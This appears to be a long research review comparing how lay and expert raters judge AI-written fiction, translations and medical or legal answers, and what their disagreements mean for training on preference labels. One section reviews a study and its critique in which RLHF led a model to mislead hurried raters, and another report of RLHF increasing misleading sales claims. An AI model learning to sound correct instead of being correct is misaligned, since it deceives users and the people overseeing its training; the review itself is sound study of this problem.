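To see what fine-tuning had changed in the text, Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high detection scores, while the scores made little difference to lay raters' choices. This adds little to the finding that experts disliked prompted AI, because the score in that condition almost fully separates AI excerpts from human ones. The cliché measure is more informative. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between detection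 scores and the experts' preferences before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards, so clichés were probably a small part of what put the experts off.

### Majority votes

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a smaller version of the experiment, with the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and only each group's majority verdict counted. On writing quality, the experts chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of the 150 prompted pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%. In the 90 fine-tuned pairs, the experts chose the human excerpt 37.8% of the time and the lay judges 31.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

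The experts' 82.7% does not independently confirm the larger study. The expert kappas match in the two papers, so the expert judgements are almost certainly the same ones. The figure is higher than 73% because majority voting exaggerates a preference. If three people each independently choose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, it will win the vote about 83% of the time.

Majority voting is also the most likely reason the smaller study found no significant gap after fine-tuning. It reduced 270 expert judgements and 450 lay judgements to 90 verdicts from each group. With so few verdicts, a gap must be about 14 points to be significant. The observed gap was 6.7 points, and even the larger study's 12-point gap would not have been significant. The larger study used every judgement, including 1,890 from lay raters, so it could detect a much smaller difference.

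The lay judges may have differed too. In the larger study, each lay rater chose the fine-tuned AI excerpt about 70% of the time, which should give AI a majority among five judges in nearly 80% of pairs. In the smaller study, AI won a majority in only 69% of pairs, so its lay judges were apparently less keen on AI, whether by chance or because of who signed up. The smaller study had too few verdicts to show that experts and lay readers agree about fine-tuned AI, and the larger one is the better guide.

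Chakrabarty and Dhillon's abstract also overstates the result when it says that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing". On the prompted pairs, lay judges preferred the AI writing in 56% of 150 verdicts, which could easily be chance. The preference is credible because of the larger study's 2,850 lay judgements.

The smaller paper also breaks the results down by model. Among the prompted models, experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while lay judges preferred GPT-4o, which won only 12% of its comparisons when experts judged. A developer choosing a model for literary prose would have picked a different one depending on which group they asked, although the ranking is rough because it rests on 50 pairs per model. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's win rate among experts about fivefold but did not significantly change its win rate among lay judges. Some of the lay raters' shift in the larger study,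 from 57% to 70%, may therefore reflect the absence of the other two models.

### How far the fiction results reach

Both papers compared AI writing with people's imitations of famous authors, not with the authors' own work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the original passages because readers might have recognised them. A lay reader who prefers GPT-4o's imitation of Han Kang to a graduate student's might still prefer Han Kang's own writing. Writing programmes don't mainly teach mimicry, and the researchers concede that their writers may not have been very good at it.

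The procedure may have helped the fine-tuned excerpts. The researchers had GPT-4o correct their grammar, typing errors and awkward phrasing, and they regenerated any excerpt that left out part of the required content. They describe no such clean-up for the human excerpts, and one of their published examples misspells "fantasizing". They also told raters to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which could have drawn attention to smoothness over originality.

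Another problem is that the expert judges were also competitors. They had trained in similar programmes and may have liked the human excerpts partly because the excerpts resembled the prose those programmes encourage. Their shared training could also have raised their agreement with one another. But loyalty to their own kind of writing alone can't explain why they preferred the fine-tuned AI.

The excerpts were too short to test plot or character development. The models date from 2024, so the finding that experts disliked prompted AI prose is about models of that time. If a newer model avoids the habits that annoyed the experts, prompting alone might narrow the gap.

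### Translated novels

Lay readers preferred ChatGPT's poems and, by a smaller margin, prose by prompted AI. If they simply liked the way AI writes, they should also prefer AI translations of novels.

Thai, Karpinska and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature*, hired three professional literary translators, one each for French, German and Russian. The translators read paragraphs in the original language and chose between a published English translation and one by Google Translate, without knowing that either was by a machine. They preferred the published translation 84% of the time. Three other raters, with extensive experience in creative writing, copy-editing or English literature, saw only the English versions and preferred the published one 85% of the time.

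Both groups were experts of some kind, so the close match between them is no evidence about lay readers. Despite this match, they disagreed over particular paragraphs. In one case the three English specialists all chose the published translation, partly because it flowed better, but the translator rejected it for mistakes that changed the meaning, such as turning a "European-educated chef" into a "trained European chef". In another, the specialists all preferred Google Translate's contemporary wording, but the translator pointed out that it had turned a lord into a bard. A reader who doesn't know the original can't reliably catch such mistakes, however good their taste in English prose. Translators and other readers therefore judge differently partly because they have different information.

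Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested much newer AI on people who read for pleasure. They hired 15 avid readers, chosen for their reading habits rather than literary training, who reported reading 12 to 120 books a year. The excerpts came from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels whose English translations appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Two AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, translated each excerpt and revised the translation over several rounds.

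Each reader read both versions of an excerpt of about 8,000 words from each of two books and decided which version they would rather continue. The human translation won 19 of the 30 comparisons, which could be chance. After at least a day's break, the readers compared the same excerpts side by side in chunks of about 300 words. They chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), a statistically significant preference. They also rated the human translations as smoother and more acceptable for publication.

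(The odds ratios in this study follow a different convention from those in the fiction study. Ferstler and colleagues report 1.73 for a preference of about 63%, while a larger ratio, 1.87, meant only 58% for Chakrabarty and colleagues.)

So lay readers don't always favour AI text. The quality of the human writing is a likelier explanation for when they do than short passages alone. A published translator's finished work is harder to beat than a graduate student's imitation written for $75. These chunks were also shorter than many of the fiction excerpts, yet the human translators did better on them than on the full excerpts. Lay judges in the fiction experiments often explained their choices by how easily a passage read, and these readers praised the human translations for their ease and clarity. They may have applied much the same standard and found that the human version met it better.

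The study had only 15 readers, all of them keen, so the result may not extend to people who rarely read novels. The preference also varied by book, and few readers rejected the AI versions outright. They were fairly or very willing to keep reading after 54% of the AI excerpts, compared with 66% of the human ones. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, guessing correctly in 17 of 30 cases, but tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. They may have believed a version was human because they preferred it, as may also have happened with the poems that Chen and colleagues reanalysed.

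Ferstler and colleagues also tried automatic measures of translation quality, including language-model judges, and all of them favoured the AI translations. A developer who used those judges to label the pairs would have trained a reward model to give higher scores to the translations that these readers liked less.

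## Do lay raters and experts differ on medical, legal and technical answers?

The translator who noticed that Google Translate had turned a lord into a bard had found a mistake that anyone who could read the original could confirm. Medical, legal and technical answers also contain many claims that someone with the right knowledge can check, so a lay rater who prefers the worse answer may simply be wrong.

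*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone on the telemedicine site HealthTap who asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3, an early language model, answered that the surgery might help.

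Suppose the doctor is right, and two raters pick GPT-3's answer, one because they think it's correct and the other because it's easier to read. Only the first has made an error that can be checked against evidence, but both leave the same preference label.

Some lay preferences for AI answers are clearly matters of taste. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers consistently preferred a language model's explanations, even though these scored lower on experts' measures of good health communication, such as persuasive strategies and fit with moral and social values. The readers seem to have liked the clear structure and neutral tone. No medical fact makes that preference a mistake, though this doesn't settle whether taste can be mistaken.

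To find checkable errors, a researcher needs lay ratings of some answers and an independent grade for the accuracy of the same answers.

### Legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. In the first, 100 people each read 18 cases about traffic, planning and property law. Nine came with advice from the language model GPT-4o and nine with advice from one of three lawyers who specialised in those fields. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half knew who had written each piece of advice, and half did not. The second experiment repeated the version with the source hidden.

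| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. It was not significant when they knew the source. The gaps are small on a nine-point scale, but if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave the model the higher average rating.

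In the third experiment, another 110 people read the same advice and guessed who had written it. Given one text by a lawyer and one by the model, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers deleted the openings of three of the model's answers for this experiment because they began with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Those openings were apparently still in the first two experiments, where they could have made the model's advice more convincing to people who didn't know the source.

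Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the advice was right, and they recommend that legal experts do so in future work. Their experiments therefore show that lay people preferred the model's advice, but not whether that preference was a mistake.

The published examples give some reason for suspicion. In one, a council has refused permission for a metal fence. The lawyer says that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The model advises complying with the council. If the lawyer is right, a typical homeowner who followed the model's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build. One case is weak evidence about the other 17, but all the answers and raw ratings are public, so a few lawyers could grade the advice and find out how often people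 trusted the wrong version.

### Medical answers graded for accuracy

Shekar and colleagues had four physicians judge whether GPT-3's answers to 150 HealthTap questions were accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the options. The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then showed 96 members of the public a mix of these answers and answers by HealthTap's doctors, without naming the source. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and the other ratings run from 1 to 5.

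| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The public rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, with no significant differences between the two. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers higher than the low-accuracy ones, but only slightly.

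It's less clear that lay readers were wrong to rate the low-accuracy AI answers as highly as the doctors' answers. An answer could fall in the low-accuracy group with one "yes" and three "maybes", so the group included doubtful answers as well as bad ones. The physicians who graded accuracy also apparently knew they were grading AI. Other physicians who rated the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, while those who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower. Part of the "low accuracy" may therefore reflect the graders' prejudice against AI. The safest conclusion is that lay readers were only slightly sensitive to accuracy, and the title's claim that people "over trust" AI goes somewhat further.

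*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of three models from 2025. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five licensed physicians and ten lay people, none of them medical students, rated all 90 answers. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and urgency. The lay raters gave all three models similarly favourable scores.

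However, the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay raters judged whether the answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and possible to act on. There was also little for the lay raters to miss, since the physicians flagged just one invented fact in 450 assessments. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Training a model on lay ratings of clarity could therefore push it away from the answers that physicians consider best, even if no rater made an error.

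Lay raters can also trust AI too little. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three other oncologists graded the accuracy of both sets of replies, and 20 people in treatment for cancer rated how much they trusted the replies.

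| | Physicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms and tests: fully accurate | 95% | 92% |
| Explaining symptoms and tests: at least moderately trustworthy | 77% | 78% |
| Treatment decisions: fully accurate | 98% | 97% |
| Treatment decisions: at least moderately trustworthy | 93% | 51% |

Patients trusted GPT-4's explanations as much as the physicians', but trusted its treatment decisions far less, even though its accuracy nearly matched the physicians' on treatment decisions and was further behind on explanations. Their trust evidently depended on something other than accuracy as the oncologists graded it. The paper reports the smaller accuracy gap as significant and the larger one as not, which doesn't fit its own counts.

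On treatment decisions, both replies were fully accurate at least 94% of the time. A patient who preferred the physician's reply in one of those cases hadn't made a checkable error, and may have been responding to a real difference, such as how well the reply fitted the person's situation. But a developer who took the patients' low trust as evidence of medical mistakes would have been badly misled.

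### How often physicians agree

All of these grades came from clinicians, who also disagree with each other. The largest recent set of figures comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing AI. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an AI answer met a written criterion. Most cases had only two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. On a separate measure used by HealthBench's creators, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

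The physicians judged that an answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Even with medical degrees and a written criterion, the physicians therefore had a kappa of a little under 0.4, roughly the same as the three writers who judged the quality of prompted AI fiction.

Hardly any of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones. This is partly because the researchers estimated an answer's quality from the same judgements, but a weaker version of the pattern remained when they corrected for that. Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Developers could therefore avoid some of the disagreement by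 giving physicians a fuller description of the patient.

Graders can also agree on which answer is better while disagreeing about factual accuracy. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, labelled beginner, advanced and expert, compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medication. Each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and they agreed poorly on which answers contained errors.

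A lay rater who disagrees with one physician about a borderline answer is not necessarily wrong. The evidence that the rater is wrong is much stronger when several physicians agree, or when a record or test result settles the question.

### Technical translation

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations, and the professionals ranked the translation systems differently than crowd workers did. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) cite that work in *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* as evidence that crowd ratings are less reliable when the translations are good, and they hired only professionals for their own study.

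Six translators, each with more than five years' experience of Chinese and English, compared 40 of GPT-4's translations with professional ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the human version somewhat more often, but two translators agreed, on average, on only about 62% of the comparisons, a kappa of roughly 0.2. Two of the fifteen pairs of translators agreed on exactly half the comparisons, which is no better than chance.

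Yan and colleagues then had annotators mark individual errors and their severity in a larger set of news, technology and biomedical texts. Agreement was still modest, with an average kappa of 0.32 for whole segments, but the annotators could now distinguish levels of skill. GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators and clearly more than senior ones. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether they still rank translations differently from professionals. It does suggest that when two translations are both good, even a professional's choice between them is a noisy label, and a list of errors is more informative.

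An ancient medical writer provides a more extreme test. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Half came from *On Mixtures*, an expository work with two published English translations. The rest came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked the errors in each translation, ignoring style, and calculated a score:

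$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{minor} + 5 \times \text{major} + 25 \times \text{critical}}{\text{words in the passage}}$$

In a 215-word passage, one critical error lowers the score by nearly 12 points. The researchers counted 95 or more as a high pass and 87 to 95 as a low pass, so an otherwise perfect translation with two critical errors fails.

The expository passages averaged 95.2 and the recipes 79.9. The recipe average is not a typical recipe score, because eight of the ten recipe passages scored within four points of the expository text. The other two must have averaged about 35 or less to pull the mean down that far. Both contained many rare technical terms, and passages with rarer terms scored lower (a correlation of −0.97).

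A reader without Greek would have had little chance of spotting those two. A wrong plant or mineral in a list of ingredients can read as smoothly as the right one, and there was no published translation to compare it with. The other passages might even have given the reader a good opinion of the models. This is an inference, since only specialists rated the translations, but the English readers who missed Google Translate's bard were at the same disadvantage.

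### Training on raters who can't check

If raters can't spot certain errors, training on their ratings doesn't penalize those errors and may even reward a model for hiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The raters were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the story but had only three minutes. In a second task, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check a program.

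After RLHF, raters' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points in three setups, while correctness barely changed. In one setup, where raters judged answers to questions about stories, their error rate rose from 43% to 59%, worse than guessing, and they accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. The correct answers came from other readers who had no time limit. The raters mainly lacked time, and more training in literature might not have helped them.

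Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that it had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of examples. The reward model never saw the story at all. With so little chance to learn to answer correctly, the model could only learn to sound correct. When they re-ran one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness.

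The critics didn't repeat the experiment with human raters. The shortened stories also can't be the whole explanation, because the problem didn't return when the critics shortened the stories again but kept their other changes. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long articles. Many raters do lack that time, but the critics point out that the researchers never mentioned this choice in their paper.

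So people did approve more wrong answers from this model, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The critics accept the general danger and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common in the same model's sales advice.

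### What lay raters judge well

Lay people do reasonably well on familiar health problems. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about chatbot advice for chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. Each problem had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. For all five problems, more people believed each accurate answer than the inaccurate one, so a majority of a large enough panel would probably have ranked both accurate answers above the inaccurate one every time.

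Individual raters were less dependable. Only 42% rejected the bad advice about chest pain, compared with 77% for heartburn, so people were worst at spotting errors in one of the cases where errors matter most. The researchers also classified the answers themselves, without a clinician, and had an AI write the inaccurate ones deliberately. Those errors may be more obvious than the ones a good model makes by accident.

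Lay people are also the right judges of whether they understand an answer. A physician can check whether a simplified answer is still accurate, but can't tell whether a patient can follow it.

The same is true of how a reply feels to a patient, and here Bai and colleagues found that experts can be poor substitutes. Their oncologists and patients also rated the replies for empathy. These are the shares that each group rated "great" or "excellent":

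| | Oncologists rating physicians | Oncologists rating GPT-4 | Patients rating physicians | Patients rating GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms and tests | 6% | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | 30% | 47% | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than the physicians in both kinds of conversation, but the patients rated the physicians as more empathetic. If the aim is for cancer patients to feel understood, the patients' ratings are the better evidence, and a developer who relied on the oncologists' ratings would have trained the model towards replies that patients found less empathetic.

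## Why do lay and expert raters reach different verdicts?

Some disagreement arises because specialists know facts that lay readers don't, so they can spot, for example, a wrong ingredient in one of Galen's recipes. Missing facts explain much less of the disagreement over a poem or a page of fiction, because every rater has the same words to judge. Lay readers may like what is easy to read, or experts may be tired of phrases that still seem fresh to other people. The two groups may also notice different things, answer different questions or put in different amounts of effort, and some raters may be guessing which text a machine wrote. These explanations overlap, and few studies have tested one against another.

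### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a text or image. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that the more easily people process something, the more they enjoy it. Ease is mildly pleasant, and people mistake that pleasure for a response to the object. The theory covers both the ease of perceiving something, such as print with good contrast, and the ease of understanding it.

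The best evidence comes from experiments that change how easily people process an object without changing the object itself. Winkielman and a colleague showed people pictures, each just after a string of letters. People liked a picture most after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related one ("key" before a lock) and least after an unrelated one ("snow" before a desk). The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that background music might be influencing their feelings, presumably because they then stopped treating the feeling as information about the picture. Reber and Schwarz showed people circles at different contrasts for 0.3 to 10 seconds. Contrast affected how much people liked the circles at short durations but not at ten seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see.

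Circles and drawings of dogs are very different from poems, and Reber and colleagues concede that most of this research concerns mild reactions. They also separate aesthetic pleasure from aesthetic value, since a modern painting can have value without being pleasant to look at. Still, the theory fits how lay readers respond to poems. According to a passage that Davis quotes, when Porter and Machery's readers explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they used variations on "doesn't make sense" more often for the human poems. The beginners' lead over professional poets also disappeared when Lamb and colleagues switched to children's verse.

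Ease of processing seems to matter less to experts. In one study that Reber and colleagues cite, people without musical training preferred standard chord progressions, while trained musicians did not. Reber and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training may make complex work easier to process, in which case a poet who enjoys a difficult poem would also be responding to that ease. Or experts may be drawn to simple work just as lay people are, but correct for this because they also consider the ideas behind a work and their field's norms of good taste.

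A researcher could distinguish between these two explanations by asking poets to rate ease, enjoyment and quality separately. If training makes difficult poems easy, poets should find them nearly as easy as simple ones. If poets are correcting for ease, they should find simple poems easier, and perhaps more enjoyable, but still rank them lower.

Testing whether ease causes the gap between the groups is harder, because an easier poem usually has different words. One solution is to give half of the lay raters a short paraphrase of the difficult poem before they choose, and the other half an irrelevant note of the same length. If difficulty causes the gap, the choices of the raters with the paraphrase should be closer to the experts'. A paraphrase might also draw attention to things they would have missed, so a second test could print the same poems in a clear or an awkward font, which affects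 ease without adding information about the poem.

### When difficulty is pleasant

In a 2010 study described in *Art Seeking Understanding*, an annotated bibliography from the University of Glasgow, the psychologist Paul Silvia tried something close to the paraphrase test. He gave 50 students two abstract poems, and half of the students also received a clue to the second poem's meaning. They rated that poem about 1.2 points more interesting and about 2.7 points less confusing than the students without the clue did. Both groups read the same words, so the difference came from how well they understood the poem. But the students rated interest, not merit, and the study didn't compare them with poets.

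According to Silvia, something new or complex interests people who think they can make sense of it and confuses people who think they can't. The same poem by Eliot could therefore interest a poet and confuse a casual reader, even if both read it carefully. Silvia's account is more specific than fluency theory, which is hard to use to predict whether a difficult work will bore, confuse or intrigue someone. *Visualizing the Impact of Art* reports that Silvia criticises fluency theory for predicting only a general attraction or aversion.

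In Silvia's 2013 experiment, 174 people rated 11 images, mostly abstract works that combined letters, words and pictures. The experiment measured expertise with the Aesthetic Fluency Scale, which assesses knowledge of art. People with higher scores found the images more interesting and less confusing, though the differences were small. Their interest also depended more on an image's novelty and less on whether they could understand it.

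That last result may not hold up. In *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* (2015), Fayn, MacCann, Silvia and colleagues had 225 students rate 18 paintings. Students who knew more about art were again more interested overall, and novelty was less likely to confuse them. But their knowledge didn't change how much novelty or understanding contributed to their interest, while the personality trait of openness did change the effect of novelty. People who are open to strange things may be more likely to study poetry, so some of what looks like the effect of training could be there before the training starts. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign volunteers to a poetry course or another course and test their preferences before and after.

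Non-experts can enjoy difficulty too. The Glasgow bibliography also summarises an experiment by Muth and colleagues in which 39 people rated 17 ambiguous modern artworks. They liked a work more when they found it more ambiguous and when it gave them stronger insights, but whether they could resolve the ambiguity made no clear difference. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) contrasts such research with the many studies that link liking to ease. Graf and Landwehr had earlier proposed that people first respond with quick pleasure or displeasure, and feel interest, boredom or confusion only if they want to think further. On this view, a lay rater with twenty poems to rate may never reach the second stage.

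### Familiar phrases

Experts have usually read more in their field than lay raters have, so they have seen its stock phrases more often. Repetition can increase liking or reduce it. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's liking for something rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, liking had increased if the repetition was hard to notice but decreased if it was obvious. Similarly, a casual reader may enjoy a stock phrase because it is easy to read, while a writer recognizes it as overused and no longer counts it in the text's favor. The experiment didn't test phrases, so this is a guess, but it would explain how the same words can please one reader and irritate another.

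Stock phrases were probably not the expert judges' main complaint in the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, since clichés explained only a small part of the experts' dislike in the larger study. But they did irritate some judges. One read an imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay by a prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and listed five versions of the same idea, including "kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions" and "jumble of contradictions". Another found an imitation of Cheryl Strayed full of platitudes, such as a line about the difference between knowing something and living it.

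Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured how far preference data reward typical text. They call this tendency typicality bias. To measure how typical a response is, they used the probability that a base model, a language model that hasn't yet learned from preference labels, gives to its words. They then split the score that raters' choices imply into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

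Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability of the response, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If the weight $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good responses.

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset where raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked which response the raters had found more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. A response whose typicality relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average had a 59% or 60% chance of being rated more helpful, compared with about 41% for a response one standard deviation below average.

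A modest bias can have a large effect once a developer trains on the labels. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good responses, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, so a joke that the base model would tell four times as often as another becomes 16 times as likely. In their example, a model answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged. The measured weights can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues averaged typicality over the length of the response, while the formula uses the whole response.

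The analysis doesn't divide raters by expertise, so it doesn't show that lay raters are more biased than experts. When two responses have equal scores for correctness, the more typical one may still be clearer or better organised, and raters may have found it more helpful for that reason rather than because it was typical.

Zhang and colleagues checked four more datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five base models. They report that the preferred response was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but their chart includes a lower figure, 51.6%, for summaries that people had compared. With 2,500 pairs, a difference that small could be chance. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, yet its range of 57.5% to 60.2% was about the same as that of a later version of HelpSteer. GPT-4 may have learned to prefer typical responses from human raters, but the similar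 figures make it harder to treat the bias as a direct measurement of human psychology.

Experts might have the same bias as lay raters but overrule it. *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* describes an expectation that experts in art and design will suppress their automatic response to typical objects and rely on their knowledge instead.

An experiment could separate the ease and overexposure explanations, since they predict opposite effects of repeated reading on taste. One group of lay readers would spend two weeks reading stories full of the same stock phrases, while a control group would read stories without them. Both groups would then choose between new passages. If people like phrases because they are easy to process, the first group should like the stock phrases more than the control group does. If experts dislike clichés because they have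 seen too many, the first group should like them less.

### The reasons raters wrote down

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge to explain each choice in two to five sentences and to quote from the excerpts. The experts wrote 126 words on average and the lay judges 79. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow, and described emotional effects in general terms such as "moving". Experts wrote about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and quoted specific lines more often. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose style is known for long sentences.

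In three published pairs of reasons, an expert and a lay judge discuss the same excerpts. One pair concerns a story in which a man called Kant comes out to his family, friends and coworkers by email. The expert preferred the second version because its narration lets some of Kant's own voice through, and quoted a long, exasperated sentence about the email as an example of his humour and self-deprecation. The expert also thought slang such as "turbocharged Like button" made Kant believable as a millennial who is addicted to the internet. The lay judge had to reread the second version and found its conversational style hard to follow. This judge preferred the first version, which used simple language, and found it more effective.

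Both judges noticed the passage's conversational voice but disagreed about its value. The expert considered it the main strength, while the lay judge considered it a flaw. The second pair of reasons is similar. The lay judge agreed that an abstract passage about art and the city suited its subject and conveyed complex ideas well, but preferred the other version because it was easier to follow and set the scene better. The expert preferred the abstract version and found the other simplistic.

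In the third pair, both judges preferred the fine-tuned AI's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to the human one. The expert credited its rhythm, especially a run of clauses with the same structure, while the lay judge quoted a sentence about a wild berry and called it a beautiful image. People can attend to different things and still produce the same preference label.

The researchers picked the three pairs as illustrations, so the pairs can't show how common these patterns are, and the paper gives no count of how often each group mentioned each feature. Written reasons are also a poor guide to what caused a choice. The experts had all taught writing to undergraduates, so they had practice at explaining why a passage works. A lay judge might respond to a narrator's voice but lack the vocabulary to describe it, and write that the passage "flows well".

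Having to give reasons can change what people choose. Reber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to explain why they liked a poster then chose posters that they enjoyed less at home than did people who followed their gut preference. Lay raters who only click on the better text may therefore choose differently from judges who must give reasons.

To test whether attention is what matters, a researcher could ask half of the lay judges to underline the places where they hear the narrator's voice before they choose. If they had been overlooking the voice, their choices should move towards the experts'. If they underline the right sentences and still pick the plainer version, they have noticed the voice and don't value it as much. (It is also possible to estimate from a large set of ratings how much weight each group gives to each feature, without asking for reasons.)

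### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 expert writers took part in hour-long interviews. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs of excerpts with the judges' reasons. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI excerpt to a colleague's. The writers then learned where the excerpts came from.

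Several writers reconsidered their judgments. One recalled "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Another observed that when passages are short and lack context, readers often go with their first reaction, which favors smooth, polished writing. These writers had given the kind of reasons that experts give, yet they suspected that ease had influenced them as well. That fits Reber and colleagues' idea that experts are drawn to ease and only sometimes correct for it.

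The interviews are weak evidence on their own. The writers had just learned that they had preferred a machine's writing, which several found upsetting, and saying they had judged only by readability is more comfortable than saying the machine wrote better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon don't report how many of the 21 gave an explanation like this.

A firmer test would limit the experts' time. If experts have to think to correct for how easy an answer is to read, those given thirty seconds per pair should choose more like lay raters than those given ten minutes. If their taste has changed so much that plain writing no longer appeals to them, the time limit should make little difference.

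### Different questions and different effort

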